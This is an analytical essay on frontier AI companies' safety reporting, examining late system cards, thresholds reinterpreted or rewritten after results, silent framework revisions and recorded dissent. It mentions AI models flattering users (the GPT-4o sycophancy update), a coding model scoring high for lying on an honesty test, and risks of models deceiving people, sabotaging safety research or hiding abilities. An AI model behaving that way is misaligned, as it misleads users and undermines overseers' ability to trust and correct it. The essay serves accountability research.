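Google first labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and then a "preview", but it offered the model through its public developer site and said it was making it widely available to American college students. A preview can be a real precaution if few people have access, but for those who do, it can be as dangerous as a finished product. A developer may also learn things from a preview that belong in the long technical report. That might justify postponing the report, but it does not explain why a six-page summary of completed tests took three weeks.

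This defence is stronger for OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI first released it to subscribers on its most expensive plan, who had access before the system card was published. The card came out on the day OpenAI extended access to the much larger group on cheaper plans.

Google also said it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. These can behave quite differently from the original model. Publishing one report per family is reasonable only if somebody checks that each new version does not differ much from the one in the report.

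OpenAI said it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This argument has some merit. OpenAI tested o3, published its system card two days after GPT-4.1 came out, and judged it to be below the danger threshold. A weaker model from the same company would probably be below it too. However, GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose evaluation had found some risks, and a weaker model can still be easier to misuse if its safeguards are worse. Kahn and Nolan point out that, without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold.

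OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many risky tasks. Its two writers had noticed the lack of Pro cards after one of them, Parv Mahajan, mistakenly spent $6,000 running biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The scores were unexpectedly high, and the pair could find no system card to compare them with.

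Commenters replied that Pro is probably the same underlying model with extra software that runs it several times and picks the best answer. If so, they argued, a developer that has shown the model to be safe even when a skilled attacker uses it has also shown this for Pro. The writers accepted most of this and corrected their post. But they also found that OpenAI had once tested a Pro version separately. It ran biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version because the extra computation could raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold.

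That precedent weakens the case for never testing Pro separately, though OpenAI may have tested later versions without publishing the results. Meta was more open about Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, publishing a separate report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta concluded that the mode might amplify existing abilities but created no new kind of risk, so the existing safeguards were adequate. The same question applies to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, another mode built on a documented model.

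### From promises without dates to a legal deadline

The companies' promises could not settle these arguments in 2025 because they set no deadlines. Google, OpenAI and others agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including the results of adversarial tests of "fitness for deployment". That phrase implies that the tests come before deployment, but the pledge did not say when the report was due. The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 did not say either. Google could therefore call its report "forthcoming" and maintain that it had broken no promise. The White House pledge also covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, which helps OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1.

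Researchers who checked compliance had no date to check against either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on whether they publicly report each of seven things: capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and the adversarial tests used to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. Every company earned the point for capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market incentives. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed the points for limitations and suitable uses. None of the seven items concerns timing, so a card published three weeks after launch would earn as much as one published the day before. The paper's evidence also ends at the end of 2024, before any release in the table.

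California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A public preview would therefore normally count as deployment. It is less clear whether a Pro mode is a "substantially modified version". The 28 April date on Meta's report does not by itself establish a breach, which would also depend on whether the Act covers Muse Spark and what else Meta published at launch.

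The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on a model by the time they place it on the European market. Those acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if they first submit an interim report. The Code sets no deadline for the public summary, so the AI Office may have received its report on time even if the public document came out late.

A legal deadline gives the public information earlier, but it also makes on-time publication a weaker marker. In the earlier invented example, the on-time rates were 90% for reviews that drive decisions and 60% for those that only build a record, so an on-time report raised a reader's estimate that the review drives decisions from 50% to 60%. If a law raised those rates to 99% and 97%, the same report would leave the estimate at just over 50%, because nearly every developer would meet the deadline whatever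 its review was for.

A late report would still lower the estimated probability that the review drives decisions from 50% to 25%, because with those rates 1% of reports from decision-driving reviews would be late, compared with 3% of reports from other reviews. But late reports would be rare, and some would result from disputes over what counts as a new model.

The deadline is also easy to meet. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill became law, described the bill's approach as "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the documents. A company can set its launch date first, have staff summarise whatever tests are complete, and publish the summary on the morning of the launch.

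### Studies that come after the commitment

American environmental law has dealt with the same problem for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court considered a case in which an agency did the study after it had already committed to the action.

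The case concerned the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State that wanted to resume hunting gray whales. In March 1996 the government signed an agreement to support the tribe's request for a quota from the International Whaling Commission. Its environmental assessment, which found no significant impact, was not finished until October 1997, shortly before the commission approved the quota. The court held, by two votes to one, that the assessment came too late because the government had already made a firm commitment, which made an objective assessment unlikely. It ordered the government to suspend the agreement and start the assessment again.

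The government finished the study before anyone could hunt under the quota, so it passed a simple comparison of dates. The court instead looked at when the agency had bound itself, which it could establish from a signed and dated contract. Outsiders rarely have anything similar for an AI release. Useful substitutes would include a launch date announced before testing ended, or a contract that promised customers the model by a certain day.

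The agency carried out a new assessment and in 2001 again found no significant impact. Doing the assessment before the decision gave it a chance to influence the outcome, but could not make the officials who wanted the hunt any more open to an adverse finding.

The federal rules have since become looser. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, which had barred agencies from committing resources in ways that would prejudice a decision before it was final. The Act remains in force, and agencies now apply it through their own procedures. Also in 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer substantially to agencies over the content of these studies. *Metcalf* is still a clear account of why the order matters, despite these changes.

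Psychologists have found a related effect in individuals. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people think when they expect to have to justify their judgements to others. People tend to think more carefully and self-critically if they learn this before they form an opinion. If they learn it after committing themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending what they have decided.

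The first effect is also strongest when people do not know what their audience wants to hear, and when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. When people know the audience's view, they often just move towards it, as a safety team might if it knows its chief executive wants to launch.

For AI developers, this means that when reviewers learn they will have to publish may matter more than when they publish. Under SB 53 they know from the start, which could improve the review, even though it makes a card published on time less informative to outsiders. The findings also suggest that a card written after launch should be read with some care. Its test scores may be as good as any others, but its arguments for why the risk was acceptable come from people who already have a decision to defend. Much of the research tested individuals in laboratory experiments,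 so it is uncertain how strongly the effects apply to a committee with billions of dollars at stake.

### Publishing the dates of the tests

The most direct remedy is for developers to publish the missing dates. The British lawmakers made a similar request of Google, asking it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish its reports on a set timeline, and name the outside testers for each release and the exact testing timelines.

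Other proposals cover parts of the same record. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes recording the dates of access but not the dates of testing. *Evaluation Cards* includes logs of test runs in its reporting framework but leaves commitments made before a run to separate systems such as preregistration, in which researchers file their plans before they see results.

A useful timeline for a release would give the start and end of each major test, the version of the model tested, the day the decision-makers received the result, and the day they approved the launch. Readers could then see whether the most worrying test ended six weeks before the launch or the night before, and whether the developer tested the version it released or an earlier one. Publishing these details should not reveal how to build a weapon or get around a safeguard. Developers must already have most of this information.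 Meta, for example, says it evaluated Muse Spark at regular intervals during training and again before release.

A company could still manipulate the timeline because it would be reporting on itself, although an outside auditor could hold time-stamped copies of the test logs. The approval date would be much harder to verify, because executives can decide in April and sign the form in June. In the Makah case, the formal finding came in October 1997, and only the earlier contract showed that the government had committed itself 19 months before.

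## Were the danger thresholds fixed before the results were known?

A capability threshold constrains a developer only if its model could exceed it, and a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the model's score can always set it higher than that score. Suppose a company decides in March that a score of 60 on a cyber test means danger, and in May its new model scores 65. The company then has an adverse finding and must delay, add safeguards or explain itself. If it instead sees the 65 first and then sets the threshold at 70, it has no adverse finding to respond to.

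This need not involve dishonesty. There are often decent arguments for both 60 and 70, and people who know that one threshold would cancel a launch will tend to find the arguments for the other more convincing. *Registered Reports* describes the same problem in peer review, where reviewers' existing beliefs are likely to affect how they judge a study's quality once they know its results.

A company can also benefit from seeing the results before choosing which test counts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of reaching the danger threshold on any one test. If the company names a single test in advance, the model has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the company runs three independent tests and picks one afterwards, the chance that at least one score is below the threshold is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%.

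### What happened when scientists had to commit first

Scientists usually hope to find an effect, and AI developers hope to find no danger. Either can get the answer they want by choosing the criterion after seeing the results. Some fields of science now require researchers to choose it beforehand.

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's design and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. In the preprint, the gap was nearly as large, at 96% against 50%, when studies that directly repeated earlier ones were excluded. Researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they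 are less sure of, so early commitment may not explain the whole difference.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in a public database before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

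In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have made that measure their main outcome after seeing the results, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop in successful results. The share of trials that compared a drug with a placebo barely changed, and drug companies had contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made successful results more likely. But reporting standards also became stricter around 2000, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. The study shows that the drop was strongly associated with registration, but it doesn't prove that registration caused it.

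Evidence from psychology also suggests that writing down a plan is not enough. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. It excluded registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results come in. The preregistered studies did not have a lower proportion of positive results.

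An AI developer's threshold is closer to plain preregistration than to a registered report, because the company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and no journal editor has agreed in advance to hold it to the plan. Setting a threshold early is therefore only modest evidence that the company's safety review drives decisions. The company's actions when a model approached the threshold are more informative.

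In 2025 and 2026, AI companies changed their danger thresholds by settling a rule's meaning as they released a model, declaring that a rule did not apply, or rewriting the rule.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: interpreting a rule at release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, and it was the first launch the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. That counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have used the uncertainty to justify leaving the safeguards off.

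OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards a High cyber-risk rating required. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework requires protections against misbehavior by a model with High cyber risk, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these protections and so broke SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

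OpenAI replied that the protections were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card published with the model. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the card clarified its intent. It also said that tests and expert judgement, including its Safety Advisory Group's, had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

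Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

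The framework's drafters may have intended OpenAI's reading. Protections against a model that acts against its developer's wishes matter more if the model can work alone for a long time. But outsiders can't tell whether a company intended this all along if it explains the intention only when it releases the model that benefits. An internal document from before the tests, or an amendment to the framework, would have been much better evidence. The extra condition also makes the rule harder to trigger, because it depends on an ability that OpenAI can't yet measure well.

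The interpretation could affect more than one specialised product. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI implemented safeguards for High cyber capability. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation into the GPT-5.3-Codex release.

### xAI's honesty limit: declaring a rule inapplicable

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear threshold. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as a ban on deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of model honesty. One week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

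xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. That argument has some force if people use the model only to write code and never rely on what it tells them. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project's newsletter and so is not neutral, replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that carries out tasks on its own. A coding model that misreports what it has done could cause serious trouble.

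The timing is a bigger problem for xAI. If coding models were a sensible exception, the company could have written it into the framework a week earlier, when it probably had a good idea of what it was about to release. An exception that first appears when a model exceeds the limit by almost 22 points is strong evidence that the limit did not control the release. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the company improved the model until it passed, which is the purpose of a threshold, or passed by luck.

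Google faced a similar question about when to test. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had done more safety evaluations before launch. If it did those evaluations, it followed its rule, but readers had no published results to check.

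### Anthropic's version 3.0: rewriting the rule

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the promise and introduced public roadmaps with safety goals, along with risk reports.

Anthropic was open about the main change. It published its reasons, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Outsiders did not learn how OpenAI had interpreted its cyber rule until the model was out.

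But being open about the change does not restore the constraint. A promise to pause matters most when a model is close to the threshold and rivals are moving fast, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in roughly those conditions. Earlier the same month, the company had written that models in the near future could, with high probability, cross its next threshold for automating AI research. The timing does not show that this prospect caused the withdrawal, since a policy rewrite of this size presumably took months.

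Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher argues that this framework is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If that is right, California's rules on changing a framework may not cover the policy that contained the promise to pause.

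### How often developers change their commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for changes to safety frameworks that readers would miss. Twelve developers had published frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and seven had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and checked each difference against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

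A change counted as material if it altered the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then sorted the material changes in each revision into three groups:

- *A*, announced: the account tells the reader that this commitment changed, and in which direction.
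- *P*, partially announced: the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it.
- *S*, silent: the account does not point to the change at all.

With *M* as the total number of material changes, there are two versions of the "silent revision rate":

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118/392). Companies at least told readers where to look for about half of the 252 changes, so it would be wrong to say they hid 64%.

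| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
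| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

Some of the changes concern the thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind's framework had described a dangerous level of AI research ability as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared it only with "historical rates", without an example figure or dates. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length the loss of its promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a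 list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The frameworks also added 173 new commitments. If those are included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu's rules count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

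Changes that weakened commitments were also harder to spot than changes that strengthened them, with strict rates of 70% and 52%. The difference ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. This fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, in which an organisation displays one thing and does another, but Zhu does not claim that anyone intended it. The people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on.

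The study's main weakness is that it relied on language models to classify the changes. A Claude model first classified all 710 commitments using Zhu's written rules, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Zhu decided the disputed cases, but no other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, so a check by people or another company's model would be valuable.

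The models agreed well on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. On the second question, two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is therefore more reliable than the strict one, because it depends only on whether the account pointed to the change at all, and the models matched Zhu's answer to that question 94% of the time. Counting by section of the document rather than by commitment lowers the lenient rate to 49% and the strict rate to 20%.

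### Claude Opus 4.6: when the tests stop discriminating

A developer can also fix its thresholds in advance and then find that they no longer help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February under the old version of the company's policy, describes such a case. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the entire job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher.

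Anthropic used "rule-out" tests, in which a score below the threshold shows that a model lacks the ability being tested, and a score above it means that the company has to look more closely. Opus 4.6 scored above the threshold on most of them. In one test, it sped up a piece of low-level software 427-fold using an experimental set of tools. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model also scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks with a threshold of 0.6.

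The automated tests were no longer useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. Several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card's summary gives the result as 0 of 16.

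Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many affirmative answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected "many" from a model that had crossed it, so readers can't tell whether five out of 16 would have been enough. The card describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who gave reassuring answers, though some of them may have misunderstood the question too. When a developer checks only the worrying answers, any corrections make the result look safer. Rae and Alexander found that managers did the same before major accidents.

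However, outsiders can make this criticism only because Anthropic published the original split and described what it did next. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had also made the answer matter less by promising, when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

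That promise suggests that a developer with no good test can still decide in advance what it will do if the evidence is unclear, even if it can't say exactly where the danger begins. The survey by itself looks like a judgement that almost any answers could have supported, but the earlier promise did make Anthropic act.

### Can a fixed threshold do harm?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has defended the move away from fixed commitments. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. If crossing a threshold means stopping while competitors continue, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

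A serious objection to strict consequences is that they could make a review less honest. Suppose a company builds ten dangerous models over several years. Reviewers under pressure might identify only two of them if the rule is to halt, but eight if the rule is to add safeguards and publish a risk assessment. With these invented numbers, the milder rule prevents more harm if the safeguards remove more than a quarter of the danger from each model, since a quarter of eight is two.

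Fixed rules can also be mistaken, and insisting on two from Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would not have made anyone safer. One required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to test the model more thoroughly, and it extended the interval to six months. The other called for a safety margin based on how much larger the next model might be, but Anthropic found that it could not measure this with confidence using its methods.

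But flexible rules don't remove the commercial pressure that Karnofsky describes. A company that decides case by case whether a model is too dangerous still loses money if the answer is yes. The pressure then affects judgements that outsiders can't check, whereas anyone could compare xAI's 71.9% with its 50% limit. A fixed threshold is useful even when a company breaks it, because outsiders can see the breach.

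The objection is therefore a good reason to choose consequences that a company could bear, and to have someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. It is a weaker reason to leave the threshold vague. A threshold fixed before the results are known can also be changed later. Researchers with a registered report can depart from their plan if they document and justify the change.

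### What a good amendment looks like

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu objects that a company can meet both requirements with a general explanation that never lists the individual commitments it changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. That is too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but the rates give no sign that it has made changes easier to see.

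Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. The nearest existing practice is the redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu found that the redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted or only partly identified two of them. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a weakened promise, so a developer could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones. Anthropic usually publishes redlines but did not publish one for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

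Version 3.1 also contains a good example of a clarification. Readers had pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for AI research could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic named both readings, said which one it meant and changed the text. It did this in a policy revision, whereas OpenAI had clarified its cyber rule in the system card of the model in dispute.

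The date of an amendment matters as much as its wording. Ideally, a developer would change a threshold before it has any results for the next model. Shortly before release is too late, because developers test early versions during training and already know how the previous model scored. If a developer finds a flaw in a threshold after results start to come in, it can apply the old threshold to the model it is testing and the new one to the model after it.

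Where that isn't practical, the developer can report the result against both the old and new thresholds. Anthropic came close to doing this in the Opus 4.6 card. In a trial where experts used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, the threshold for concern had been an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18. Anthropic lowered it to 1.8, so a model had to be more helpful before it raised concern. The company said the stricter standard better reflected the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, which was on the safe side of both thresholds, so the change did not affect the finding.

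Old versions also need to stay available. The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the texts of the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file under the same address or version label without relabeling it. Two of the replacements made material changes.

A developer could follow all of these practices and still set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years. Readers can check for this by comparing each threshold with the scores of current models. Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's main cyber tests without crossing a formal cyberattack threshold, because the company's old policy did not have one.

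## Does the record show that anyone disagreed?

Thresholds and test scores alone rarely settle whether to release a model. Somebody has to judge whether an ambiguous score counts, whether a safeguard is strong enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Competent people often disagree about these judgments, so the record of a group that reviews hard cases should occasionally show disagreement.

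Suppose eight reviewers independently assess a difficult model, and each has a 90% chance of approving it. All eight would approve it only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>), and the chance of them unanimously approving ten such models in a row is about 1 in 4,600. Real reviewers read the same results and talk to each other, so they will agree much more often than this. A long run of unanimous reviews on hard cases still needs explaining, though a single one is unremarkable.

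If a system card records no disagreement, there are three possible explanations, and the published document looks the same in each case. The reviewers may have agreed, perhaps after talking through their differences. Some may have had doubts but kept quiet because the launch was close or because they expected nobody to listen. Or someone may have objected, and whoever wrote the system card left the objection out, much as Rae and Alexander found that summaries before major accidents omitted analysts' doubts.

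As long as most developers publish no dissent, its absence is weak evidence that a review only builds a record. Suppose 10% of system cards from reviews that drive decisions contain a real disagreement, compared with 3% from reviews that only build a record. A reader who starts with a 50% estimate that a review drives decisions would raise it to 77% after finding a disagreement, but lower it only to 48% after finding none.

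### The testers who thought GPT-4o was slightly off

In one case, outsiders later learned of doubts they could not have seen at launch. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said before the update launched that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and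 later concluded that "this was the wrong call".

The testers' warning was vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The release process also had no specific test for sycophancy. A reasonable manager could have found the user data more persuasive.

OpenAI was candid about the disagreement and its reasons for overriding it, but didn't disclose how many testers had doubts or who made the decision. It published its account only after the update had failed in public. If the update had been harmless, outsiders would probably never have heard about the testers' doubts. Dissent disclosed this way tends to come from people who turned out to be right, so it is a poor guide to how often reviewers object.

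OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block future launches, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. The promise gives testers a formal influence over launches that they lacked in April.

### What counts as recorded disagreement

Some traces of disagreement tell a reader much more than others. From weakest to strongest, they are:

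1. **A general caveat.** A statement that the evidence is uncertain could come from one careful writer, even if nobody disagreed.
2. **A stated split of opinion.** The reader learns that views differed, and perhaps by how much, but not necessarily why.
3. **A named dissent with reasons.** Someone puts their reputation behind a specific objection, which others can check.
4. **A reply from the person who decided.** The reader can see that the objection reached someone with the power to act on it, and can judge the answer.

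The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a split among staff: five of the 16 Anthropic surveyed initially gave worrying answers about the model's research ability. When OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it cited the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group as a single view, so readers can't tell whether the group was unanimous. Samadi found that approval records often stay private. Any split within the group that approves a release would normally stay private too.

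### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed published disagreement of 2026 came from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". The risk is that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or to produce more dangerous AI.

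METR (2026) published its findings on 8 May. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. If it had had only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Most of the specific objections, set out in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concern the staff survey, which was Anthropic's main evidence:

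- The most reassuring answer available was that the model was "unlikely" to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and wording told staff that Anthropic was using it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. One heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards reassuring answers.
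- One of the five people Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as saying no. An accurate summary would have been 15 people below 50% and one without an answer.

METR also questioned the reasoning, pointing out that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. It also noted that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted to see the argument for it.

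METR had access to much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, some internal monitoring results and an internal review of the report. METR also drew on an earlier review, in which Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR found no reason to think the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on staff, though it had seen only summaries of them.

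A company that only wanted a flattering record would have had little reason to let METR publish this. But METR officially began its review on 6 March, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which limited what the review could achieve. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence Anthropic did not have at the time of release, including METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

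METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements staff had been asked to imagine. Those corrections would make the report more accurate, but they did not affect the release.

### Critics inside the companies

Anthropic had gone further in one respect in October 2025, when it published a risk report together with two critiques of it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against human interests in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Two named colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote one critique, and METR wrote the other. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman explained that the internal critics had the same information as the team that wrote the report and did their own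 analysis of many of the results.

Both reviews endorsed the overall risk assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the critics but did "not endorse every concern", and they published without waiting for everyone to agree. They say the drafting and the reviews substantially changed their account of the threats. The same work also supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing.

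This is a named dissent with reasons and a reply, and it had some practical effect. But it was part of a practice exercise on models already in use, so no release depended on it. The reply also came from the report's authors rather than the executives who approve releases. By contrast, METR lists the internal review of the February 2026 report as non-public evidence.

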